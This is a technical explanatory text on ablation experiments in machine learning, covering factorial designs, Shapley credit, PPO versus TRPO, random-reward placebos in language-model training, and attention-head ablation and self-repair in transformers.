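Two tools that delete the same images are fully redundant. Removing either one changes nothing, so leave-one-out assigns no credit to either, but removing both loses the whole ten-point gain. An extra input, such as the patient's age, and the layer that reads it are fully synergistic. Neither helps without the other, so removing either one loses the whole gain, and leave-one-out counts the ten points twice.

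The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. If components A and B each halve the error rate, whether or not the other is present, error falls from 40% to 20% with either one and to 10% with both. There is no interaction on a ratio scale, but the interaction is −10 in percentage points of error removed, because the component added second has less error left to remove.

Partial redundancy appears in current work on language models. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) developed a recipe for training models by reward on mathematics problems. In such training, one program generates the model's answers and another updates the model, and small numerical differences between the two disturb learning. One remedy is to compute the model's last layer with more precise, 32-bit numbers. Adding this to an early version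 of the recipe raised the projected success rate at which training levels off from 0.52 to 0.61, but removing it from the finished recipe hardly changed the projection for the same 8-billion-parameter model.

They kept the fix anyway. They argue that it matters most with their original type of loss, which they had since replaced, and removing it did hurt performance in a larger model with a different architecture. The explanation is plausible, but their two experiments differ in several components and in length, so they do not isolate an interaction between precision and loss. Training all four combinations of precision and loss with three seeds each would isolate it. At 16,000 GPU-hours per run, that would take 192,000 GPU-hours, nearly half of what the whole study used.

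### Training every combination, or a chosen fraction

A *factorial design* extends the two-by-two table to more components by training every combination. With k components that are each on or off, this takes 2^k versions, while leave-one-out takes only k + 1. Khatri and colleagues' recipe has eight components, so a full factorial design at their run length would take 256 runs and about four million GPU-hours, even with one seed per version.

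A factorial design uses runs efficiently when there are few components. Suppose a team has eight runs to study three components. With leave-one-out, it trains four versions twice each, and each effect compares two runs with two others. With a factorial design, it trains eight versions once each, and each effect compares the four runs that have the component with the four that lack it. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the standard error of each effect is 0.6 points with leave-one-out and 0.42 with the factorial design. But the factorial design estimates a different quantity, the component's average effect over all combinations of the other components. When interactions are strong, that average may not match the component's effect in any version that someone would want to use.

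*CONCORD-Rec* (2026) describes a recommender system with three main components. Its developers train all eight combinations independently with the same total training budget. They compute the interaction between two of the components with the third switched on and again with it switched off. They add a fourth component only to the best and most informative of the eight versions, which avoids doubling the number of runs.

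A *fractional factorial design* trains a chosen subset of the combinations. The price is that some effects become impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call *aliasing*. Suppose the X-ray team adds a component C that has no effect at all, and trains only four of the eight combinations:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A only | 78% |
| B only | 77% |
| C only | 70% |
| A, B and C | 80% |

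The two versions with C average 75%, and the two without it average 77.5%. C appears to lower the average by 2.5 points, although it does nothing. This difference is half of the interaction between A and B, which this design cannot separate from the effect of C.

With more components, a half fraction can avoid the most serious aliasing. A clinical trial protocol, *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum*, describes a study of five components that uses 16 of the 32 combinations. The researchers chose the 16 so that each component's own effect is aliased only with an interaction among the other four, and each two-way interaction only with a three-way one. They accepted this aliasing because, based on their theory, they expected no sizable interactions among three or more components.

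Whether that assumption suits machine learning depends on the components. In *HyperSHAP*, Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) studied combinations of hyperparameters on several benchmarks and found interactions among three or more, but individual effects and small groups explained most of the gains. Interactions between two components are harder to dismiss because developers often add several remedies for the same problem. A team studying five components is therefore better off with the 16-run design than with an eight-run design, in which two-way interactions would distort the estimated effects of single components.

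### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. To apply it to ablations, researchers consider every order in which the components could be added, record how much each component raises the score when added, and average over the orders. In the X-ray example, A adds 8 points if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 5.5. B adds 7 or 2, so its value is 4.5.

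Wever and colleagues use an equivalent formula that shows what happens to interactions. It first splits the total gain into a part for each component and each group of components, written m(S) for the group S. Component i then receives

φ(i) = sum of m(S) / |S| over all groups S that contain i,

where |S| is the number of components in the group. Here m(A) = 8, m(B) = 7 and m(A, B) = −5, so A receives 8 − 5/2 = 5.5.

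The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total gain. Components with equal contributions get equal shares, and a component that never changes the score gets nothing. If a team averages two benchmarks, each component's share of the average is the average of its shares on the two. These conditions are reasonable, but none of them concerns what would happen if someone removed a component.

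The X-ray team loses 3 points if it removes A, and another team that has neither component gains 8 if it adds A, so neither team should expect the average of 5.5. The average also doesn't distinguish redundancy from synergy. In the last two rows of the earlier table, each component gets 5 points in both cases, although removing one loses none of the gain when the components are fully redundant and all of it when they are fully synergistic. Wever and colleagues therefore report interactions as well as Shapley values.

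A component's share can also change while the method stays the same. Suppose A and B are fully synergistic and get 5 points each. If the team lists B as two components, B1 and B2, and the method needs both, then A, B1 and B2 get 3.3 points each. A's share falls by a third only because the team labeled B differently. The shares also depend on the baseline, since a component that repairs a weakness of the baseline gets less credit if the team starts from a better baseline.

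Computing exact Shapley values for k components requires all 2^k versions of the method. Averaging over a random sample of orders gives an estimate from fewer versions. For seven components, ten random orders require at most 62 versions, because all orders share the baseline and the full method, and each has six intermediate versions. The estimate has sampling error from the choice of orders as well as noise from training.

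With two components, the Shapley value equals the average effect from a factorial design, since both average a component's effect with and without the other. With three or more they can differ, because only the factorial average weights every combination of the other components equally.

### A crossed design in practice: PPO and TRPO

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) used a two-by-two design to reexamine a well-known improvement in reinforcement learning, that of proximal policy optimization (PPO) over trust region policy optimization (TRPO). Both methods train an agent in small steps so that its behavior never changes too much at once. TRPO explicitly limits the change, while PPO modifies, or "clips", the training objective so that large changes bring no extra benefit. Agents trained with PPO earned higher rewards, and researchers generally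 credited the clipping.

The standard PPO program also contained nine details that its paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. Engstrom and colleagues trained agents to move three simulated robots, using each type of step with and without such details. Each average covers at least 80 agents. The first four rows of the table show their results, and the other rows are calculated from those.

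| Reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO step, no details | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO step, no details | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO step with details | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO step with details | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| Effect of PPO step, no details | −56 | 99 | 88 |
| Effect of PPO step with details | 242 | 47 | −224 |
| Effect of details on TRPO | 259 | 423 | 444 |
| Effect of details on PPO | 557 | 371 | 132 |
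| Interaction | 298 | −52 | −312 |
| Shapley value of PPO step | 93 | 73 | −68 |
| Shapley value of details | 408 | 397 | 288 |

Ordinary PPO beat ordinary TRPO by 501, 470 and 220 points on the three tasks. Most of this gain came from the details, however the credit is divided, as Engstrom and colleagues concluded. Their numbers do not fully support their further claim that the choice of step seems to have no significant impact once the details are held fixed. On Humanoid, the PPO step raised the score by 88 points without the details and lowered it by 224 with them, so it helps when measured by add-one-in and hurts when measured by leave-one-out. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the interactions on Walker2d (298 ± 219) and Humanoid (−312 ± 60) are unlikely to be noise, while the one on Hopper (−52 ± 221) could easily be.

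Uneven tuning may account for some of the Humanoid result. Engstrom and colleagues took the details for PPO from an existing program, but searched for the best combination of details for TRPO. They also had to adapt the lowering of the learning rate, which has no direct equivalent in TRPO. The "with details" treatment therefore differs slightly between PPO and TRPO.

They then removed clipping from PPO and tuned the details of this version too. Reward fell from 3292 to 2867 on Walker2d and from 2513 to 2371 on Hopper, and rose from 806 to 831 on Humanoid. Clipping is not necessary for good performance, although the drop on Walker2d was too large to ignore.

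To find out which details mattered, they ran a full factorial design on four of the nine, which gave 16 combinations. All nine would have required 512. They ran each combination with five seeds and tuned its learning rate separately. Rescaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate and changing the initial weights each had a significant effect, while limiting how far the agent's reward predictions could move in one update had no clear effect.

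Later work confirmed that such details matter well beyond these two algorithms. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) built more than 50 design choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents to study them. Even with only two options each, 50 choices have about 10¹⁵ combinations, too many for a factorial design to cover.

Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, compared five widely used implementations of PPO on 56 video games. Three of them beat human players in half of their trials, and the other two in fewer than 15%. They traced the gaps mainly to differences in the code. They also repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of another algorithm, DDPG, which reversed two of the three outcomes they checked. A published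 effect of "PPO" or "DDPG" can therefore be partly due to one version of the code, and an ablation that takes its baseline from one library and its new method from another also compares the libraries.

### Language models as planners of ablations

Choosing which parts to ablate and what to replace them with takes knowledge of the field. Two benchmarks from 2025 measure how well language models make these choices.

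In *ABGEN*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of a research project and asked them to plan an ablation of one named component. The benchmark contains 1,500 such tasks from 807 papers on language processing. Experts rated the plans from 1 to 5 for importance, soundness and consistency with the project. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11, compared with 4.80 for plans by human experts. The gap was widest for consistency (4.00 against 4.93), which includes whether a plan contradicts the main experiment's setup. A language model used as the rater scored DeepSeek's plans and the experts' plans almost equally, so automated ratings would have missed the difference.

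*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests how well language models choose which components to ablate. One task shows them a paper up to its methods section and asks for five ablations, which a panel of language models compares with those the authors ran. The other shows a complete conference submission and asks for two missing ablations, which the panel compares with reviewers' requests. In a revised version of the study, the best model, GPT-5.4, found an average of 45% of the ablations run or requested across both tasks, and a third of its proposals matched one. On a sample from the first task, ten doctoral students scored 0.66 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.43 on a measure that combines these two rates. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the gap may have narrowed.

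Models were better at proposing to remove a component than at proposing a sensible replacement. The modifications they suggested were often just different hyperparameter values. This weakness matters because 59% of the ablations in the papers were modifications.

A model could lose points in this benchmark for proposing a good ablation that the paper did not include. This explains little of the shortfall, because when Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals, 58 matched the papers and only 7 of the other 47 were valuable. The benchmark does leave out much of what makes an ablation reliable. A proposal counts as a match if it changes the same part of the method in a similar way, even if it does not retune the ablated version, give it the same amount of computation as the full method or run enough random seeds.

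## Testing the reason given for an improvement

An ablation can show that a component raises accuracy without showing why. The X-ray team's explanation for its cleaning step was that it leaves fewer wrong labels:

cleaning step → fewer wrong labels → accuracy.

But the step also makes the training set smaller, so a run of fixed length goes over each remaining image more often. It may also delete more images of healthy patients than of sick ones, which changes the balance between the two classes. Each of these is another path from the step to accuracy. A leave-one-out ablation removes all the paths at once, so the team would see the same ten-point drop whichever path produced the gain.

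The reason matters to the hospital because, if the gain came from more passes over each image rather than from fewer wrong labels, the hospital could get the same gain by training longer on all its images.

Three kinds of experiment can test the reason itself:

- **Block the mechanism and keep the component.** The team runs the cleaning step, then puts wrong labels on random images until one in five is wrong again. If the explanation is right, the gain should disappear.
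- **Produce the mechanism without the component.** Radiologists correct the wrong labels and the team keeps every image. Accuracy should rise about as much as it did with the step.
- **Use a placebo.** The team deletes the same number of images from each class, but picks them at random. This shrinks the dataset in the same way and leaves the share of wrong labels unchanged, so accuracy should not rise.

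Suppose accuracy is 70% without the step, 80% with it and 74% with the placebo. Then four of the ten points gained don't depend on which images the step picks. The other six do, but they may not come from better labels, because images that look mislabeled may also be blurred. Correcting the labels while keeping the images would separate the effect of better labels from the effect of removing blurred images.

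An experiment that blocks the proposed mechanism is most informative when the gain remains, because the mechanism then cannot be necessary for it. If the gain disappears, the intervention may have caused other damage. For example, random label errors may hurt training more than the original errors did.

Many papers explain a gain without testing the explanation. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt complain that researchers present speculation as explanation and that later papers repeat it as fact. Their first example is the original account of batch normalization, and they include others from Steinhardt's own work. They also write that ablation is "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method".

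### Batch normalization

Batch normalization is a type of network layer that Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015. For each unit, it subtracts the unit's average over the current batch of training examples and divides by the standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and shift. Networks with these layers usually train faster.

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that every update to the early layers changes the distribution of inputs to later layers, which then have to keep readjusting. They called this *internal covariate shift* and said batch normalization helps by reducing it. Lipton and Steinhardt object that the batch normalization paper never specified how to measure the shift. A later paper still called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train.

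*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) tested an experimental condition that kept batch normalization but blocked the mechanism proposed to explain its benefit. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues trained a standard image classifier without batch normalization, with it, and with it plus random noise added to every value that came out of a normalization layer. The noise had a nonzero mean and a variance other than one, and both changed at every training step. Later layers therefore received even less stable inputs than in the network without normalization.

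The noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without it. The noise was strong enough to matter, because the same amount stopped the network without normalization from training at all. Stable input distributions therefore cannot be the main reason batch normalization helped this network.

The mean and variance of the inputs may be the wrong measure of the shift, so Santurkar and colleagues also tried a measure based on the gradient, which is the direction in which training adjusts a layer's weights. They measured how much a layer's gradient changed when training updated the layers before it. By this measure, networks with batch normalization often had more shift than networks without it.

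"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" argues that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so that the loss and its gradient change less abruptly as the weights change and training can take larger steps. The paper reports a smoother loss in networks with batch normalization and proves that, under certain conditions, adding such a layer has this effect. Three other ways of normalizing also smoothed the loss and worked about as well, although they made the distributions of layer inputs less stable than they were without normalization.

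This is weaker evidence than the noise experiment, because it shows only that smoothness and faster training occur together. The study did not include a test that kept batch normalization but removed the smoothness. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) also notes that the layer considerably reduces the size of the gradient only in certain situations, for instance when the batch is not too large. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) reports another explanation, that batch normalization smooths the loss by making very deep networks rely on shorter paths early in training. The layer's usefulness was never in doubt during this dispute, because the ablation had already established it.

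### A placebo for rewards

A more recent case is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to improve language models at mathematics. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if its final result is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. The obvious explanation for the gains is that the model learns from the rewards which answers are right.

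*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the reward and kept the rest of the training the same. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a widely used benchmark.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | It is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
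| Incorrect | It matches the untrained model's most common answer, on questions where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It puts some result in a box | 13.8 |

The random reward is a placebo because it contains no information about which answers are correct. It still produced almost three quarters of the gain from true rewards.

Other models responded differently. The two OLMo 2 models in the study improved significantly only with true rewards, and the Llama models mostly gained little or got worse with random and incorrect rewards. The result for Qwen also depended on the benchmark. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

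Part of the placebo's apparent success comes from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat a better prompt. Shao and colleagues themselves report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 64.4% of the problems without training when they made it begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". Measured from that score, true rewards add 14.1 points and random rewards add 6.4, so the placebo's share of the gain falls from 74% to 45%.

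Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama. They also found that the Qwen model does much worse when its questions are wrapped in the official chat format. Much of its apparent gain may therefore come from adapting to that format.

### Why random rewards could help at all

Shao and colleagues propose that the training algorithm strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, and that Qwen2.5-Math-7B benefits because it tends to write Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, although it could not run it. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as high as 95.6%.

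The first test of this mechanism was prompting the model to write Python code, without training it, which raised accuracy by 15 points. The second test gave the same prompt to Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, and its accuracy fell from 36.8% to 15.2%, so writing code is not generally useful.

To keep training from encouraging the use of code, Shao and colleagues added a condition to each reward: the answer could not contain the word "python". The format reward then stopped helping, as expected if its gain came from code. The incorrect reward still gave its full gain on MATH-500, so that gain does not depend on code. Shao and colleagues suggest that training may also strengthen other useful habits, such as repeating text less.

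The remaining question is how random rewards can strengthen a habit. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. With random rewards, it makes any given answer less likely as often as more likely, so on average nothing should change. But GRPO also uses clipping, like PPO. With the setting they used, it stops raising a token's probability once that probability reaches 1.2 times its old value. This holds back rare tokens more than common ones, because the limit is 2.4% for a token that starts at 2%, while a token that starts at 85% has a limit of 102%, which it can never reach.

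When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although some runs still improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues looked for the same bias without a language model, in a repeated choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted toward the option it was more likely to choose at the start, but a simpler algorithm did not. When the same researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under two algorithms without GRPO's shortcuts. GRPO raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another.

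Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite in repeated runs on the same model. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also calculated that the correction from clipping is at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the training signal. But under random rewards the rest of the signal averages out to zero, so a small correction that is always in the same direction could still matter over hundreds of steps. Their runs are better evidence than this calculation against clipping as the explanation. Both groups saw runs without clipping vary a great deal, so chance may explain part of the disagreement. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* still attributes the gains to clipping.

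### Memorized answers or a strong model

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen's training data included problems from the MATH-500 test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen reproduced none of the problems in a benchmark published after its release. Training with random rewards might therefore make the model better at recalling stored answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes the same hypothesis.

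To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Only correct rewards reliably improved Qwen on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that memorization rather than mathematical strength explains the gains on MATH-500. However, unlike MATH-500, the new problems are long calculations, and a habit that helps with word problems may not help with those.

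Chen and colleagues think the gain depends on the model's strength. They gave random rewards to a Llama model that had been trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, and it improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A smaller Qwen model, which may have seen the same test problems, did not improve. Memorized test problems are therefore not sufficient for a gain. They could still be necessary, because there are signs that the improved Llama model also descends from a contaminated model.

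Their theory accounts for only part of this. If n of G answers to a question are correct, true rewards push the correct answers up by a total of

n(G − n) / G,

before GRPO rescales the rewards. Chen and colleagues calculate how much of this push random rewards lose on average. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, so a strong model has less to lose. But the average loss is given by the same formula as the push itself, which means that random rewards lose all of it. The formula helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

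Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the quality of a model's answers fully explains its improvement. They took two saved copies of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it began training on more selective data. They trained both copies on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With answers written by the later copy, the later copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With answers written by the earlier copy, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6 points, respectively. Answer quality cannot explain the differences between the two copies, because both learned from the same answers.

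Memorized test answers are an unlikely explanation too, since the researchers generated the problems themselves. In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The best of 32 runs is a poor guide to the average, but the contrast suggests that the instruction was enough to bring out some useful behavior.

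By late 2026 researchers had not settled on an explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, calls the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) write in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that the effect of such rewards depends on which prompts the model trains on. According to *Mirage or Method?*, it depends on whether the model can already solve the task when given several attempts.

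### One placebo is not enough

Random rewards serve as a placebo, and their effect depends on the model, just as a treatment's effect does. A researcher who ran this control only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B would conclude that correct rewards hardly matter, while one who ran it only on OLMo 2 would conclude that they account for nearly the whole gain. Each conclusion would be correct only for the model tested.

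Shao and colleagues tested two methods said to need little or no supervision. One rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer, and the other trains on a single example. Both matched training with true rewards on Qwen models, but they often gave no gain on other model families. A researcher who tested only Qwen models could conclude that the new reward works or, after adding a placebo reward, that any reward would work.

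Even one control per model family may be too few. Mao and colleagues used random rewards to train twelve copies of OLMo 2 saved during the later stage of its original training. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points. For the copy with the largest average gain, the improvement came from four of eight runs, so a team that trained once could easily have missed the effect or taken it for typical.

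*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a design that avoids several of these problems. The researchers trained models to program by rewarding them when their code passed a set of tests. They compared the original tests, which let some wrong programs pass, with a stricter set. They kept the model, tasks and computation the same, used five seeds, repeated the comparison in three model families and registered their main predictions in advance. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward, but the researchers measured no change in how well the models did on new tasks.

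## Disabling parts of a trained model

In the experiments described so far, researchers retrain the model for every comparison. To find out which parts of a trained model produce a given behavior, they use activation ablations instead. Each test takes seconds, so they can disable every attention head in turn. However, the results are harder to interpret than those of a component ablation because the rest of the network has not been trained to work without the disabled part.

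### Ablating one attention head

In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each token has a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer adds its output to this list. To add the output of its attention heads, a layer puts the heads' outputs side by side and multiplies them by a matrix called the *output projection*. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score, called a *logit*, for each possible next token, and turns the logits into probabilities.

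Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one attention head helps a model repeat a list of words. The prompt is "apple chair river stone. apple chair river", and the right next word is "stone".

1. The researcher runs the model normally and records the log-probability of "stone". Say it is −0.8, which is a probability of 45%.
2. The researcher runs the same prompt again and overwrites the head's output, for example with zeros, before it reaches the output projection.
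3. The later layers run on the altered values. The log-probability of "stone" is now −1.2, or 30%.
4. The difference, 0.4 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), is the head's effect on this prompt. The researcher averages it over many prompts.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. Huang found that an existing program zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's output after the output projection had already mixed the contributions of all heads. Suppose a layer has two heads with outputs 2 and 3, and the projection computes their sum and their difference, giving 5 and −1. Removing the first head should give 3 and −3, and removing the second should give 2 and 2. The faulty program would zero the first result, giving 0 and −1, which matches neither.

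Huang ran both versions on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the faulty version correlated at only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001, and the lists again shared no heads. The faulty version runs without an error message and changes the model's predictions, so a reader could not have spotted the mistake from the results. Huang's code first checks on a small model that the intervention changes only the chosen head's numbers.

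### What to put in the head's place

Replacing a head's output with zeros is simplest, but the head may never output zeros in normal use. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. *Deletion* removes information about the prompt that later layers would have used, while *spoofing* inserts misleading information. The new value may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or conflict with the rest of the computation in a way that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures what the part contributed.

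They call a method a *total ablation* if the replacement value is independent of the prompt. Zeros, the part's average over many prompts and its value on a randomly chosen other prompt (a *resample ablation*) all qualify. Since all of them delete everything the part conveyed about the prompt, any difference in damage between them must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore look for the constant that does the least damage:

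a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(M(x, a), M(x))],

where M(x) is the model's normal prediction for prompt x, M(x, a) is its prediction when a replaces the part's value, L measures how far apart the two are, and E is the average over prompts. They call replacement by a* *optimal ablation*. No total ablation can do less damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average damage of a mixture cannot be lower than that of its best member.

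In an invented example, a part of a model outputs 10 on nine prompts out of ten and 20 on the tenth. Damage is the average distance between the original output and the value that replaces it. Replacing the output with zero does 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 units of damage. Replacing it with the mean, 11, does 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 units. The best constant, 10, does 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit. Ten of the eleven units from zeroing are therefore spoofing, which is damage caused by the inserted value rather than by the loss of the part's information.

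Li and Janson measured the real sizes in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test task. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with "John". The task also allows a *counterfactual* replacement, which takes the part's value from the same sentence with different names. The table covers attention heads and the other main type of block, MLPs, which are small networks that process each token separately.

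| Replacement | Damage in the invented example | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage (median part) | Rank correlation with counterfactual damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Other prompt | 1.8 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | – | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median part, at least 89% of the damage from zeroing came from spoofing, as did two thirds of the damage from mean ablation. The choice of replacement value also affects which parts look important, as the last column shows. Counterfactual values avoid much of the spoofing, but they need prompts that can be matched almost word for word. Because they depend on the prompt, they may also leave some useful information in place.

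Optimal ablation has drawbacks too. Researchers have to search for the constant, and it can still give the model false information if every possible value conveys something. Like mean ablation, it also misses heads that do the same thing on every prompt in the task, such as signaling that a name comes next. A constant fitted to the task will keep supplying that signal, so the head appears useless. Zeros would remove the signal but cause more spoofing, so researchers who care about such constant contributions should compare the two methods.

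### Separating a real effect from chance and general damage

Huang's copying task used lists of four words like the one above. The model predicted the fourth word correctly in 99.5% of 200 examples. The correct word's average log-probability was −0.83, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. Disabling a head could lower this to 30% without changing accuracy, if the correct word were still the most likely. On a second task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, the model got every answer wrong, so accuracy could not fall. Log-probability can change in both situations, and Huang used it for the rest of the analysis.

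Picking the five heads with the largest effects out of 144 favors heads whose effects look large by chance, so Huang picked them on half of the copying examples and measured their effects on the other half. Disabling one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474), which cuts the probability by about a third. For 1,000 randomly drawn sets of five heads, the average was 0.029 nats, or about 3%. Four of the chosen heads were in the first two layers, where damage might spread further, so Huang also drew 1,000 sets from the same layers. These averaged 0.051 nats. No random set of either kind had as large an average effect as the chosen heads (p = 0.001).

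The five heads clearly matter for copying, but they may not be specific to it. Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The average difference was 0.139 nats, which means disabling these heads also worsened performance on addition by about 0.27 nats. Almost 8% of random sets of heads had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the analysis once with 500 examples per task, after committing to report the result. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), although the effect on copying remained far above that of random heads. On DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492 nats, and no random set matched it.

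The evidence therefore supports a copying-specific effect in DistilGPT2 but not in GPT-2 small. Even for DistilGPT2, it rests on one comparison task, which the model cannot do. A task that the model does well would be a harder test, because disabling the heads could damage a working ability. Huang also used only zeros as the replacement, so spoofing may account for part of the 0.412 nats.

### Self-repair

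Disabling a part of a model may lower performance only slightly even if that part does a lot in the intact model, because later parts can compensate for it. This compensation is known as *self-repair*.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, they disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with its values on other prompts. They compared each layer's *direct effect*, what its output adds to the logit of the model's answer, with its *total effect*, how far that logit falls when the layer is disabled and later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers lose an input they may need. The response was strongest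 when a middle layer was disabled, with later layers restoring about 70% of the reduction in the logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair when they disabled single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect lost, and the model did better without the head.

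Part of this repair needs no response from any other part. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that is left. If S′ is the factor after ablation, and no other part changes its output, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

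If the original logit is 10, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the head contributed 0.5, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so 0.19 of the lost 0.5 comes back. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as rough. For one head they studied closely, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens when the head's output was replaced with values from other text, and on all tokens when it was replaced with zeros. This is partly why they advise against using zeros.

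Another part of self-repair occurs because disabling a component also removes the later responses that opposed it. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7. Disabling the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that such opposition is common in intact models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer added, more strongly when the previous layer's contribution was larger. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions. Since researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small, this kind of correction cannot be the whole explanation.

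In GPT-2, some attention heads take over when others are disabled. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, three heads called name movers do much of the copying of the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the right name's logit normally exceeds the wrong one's by 2.57, and that disabling all three name movers changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Disabling the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so testing heads one at a time misses much of their combined effect.

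Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring each head's effect in the intact model and again with the name movers disabled, then ranking heads by how much the effect grows. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The ranking no longer picked out the backups when they instead disabled other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so damage alone does not explain the result. The method requires researchers to already know the main heads.

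### Do backups switch on?

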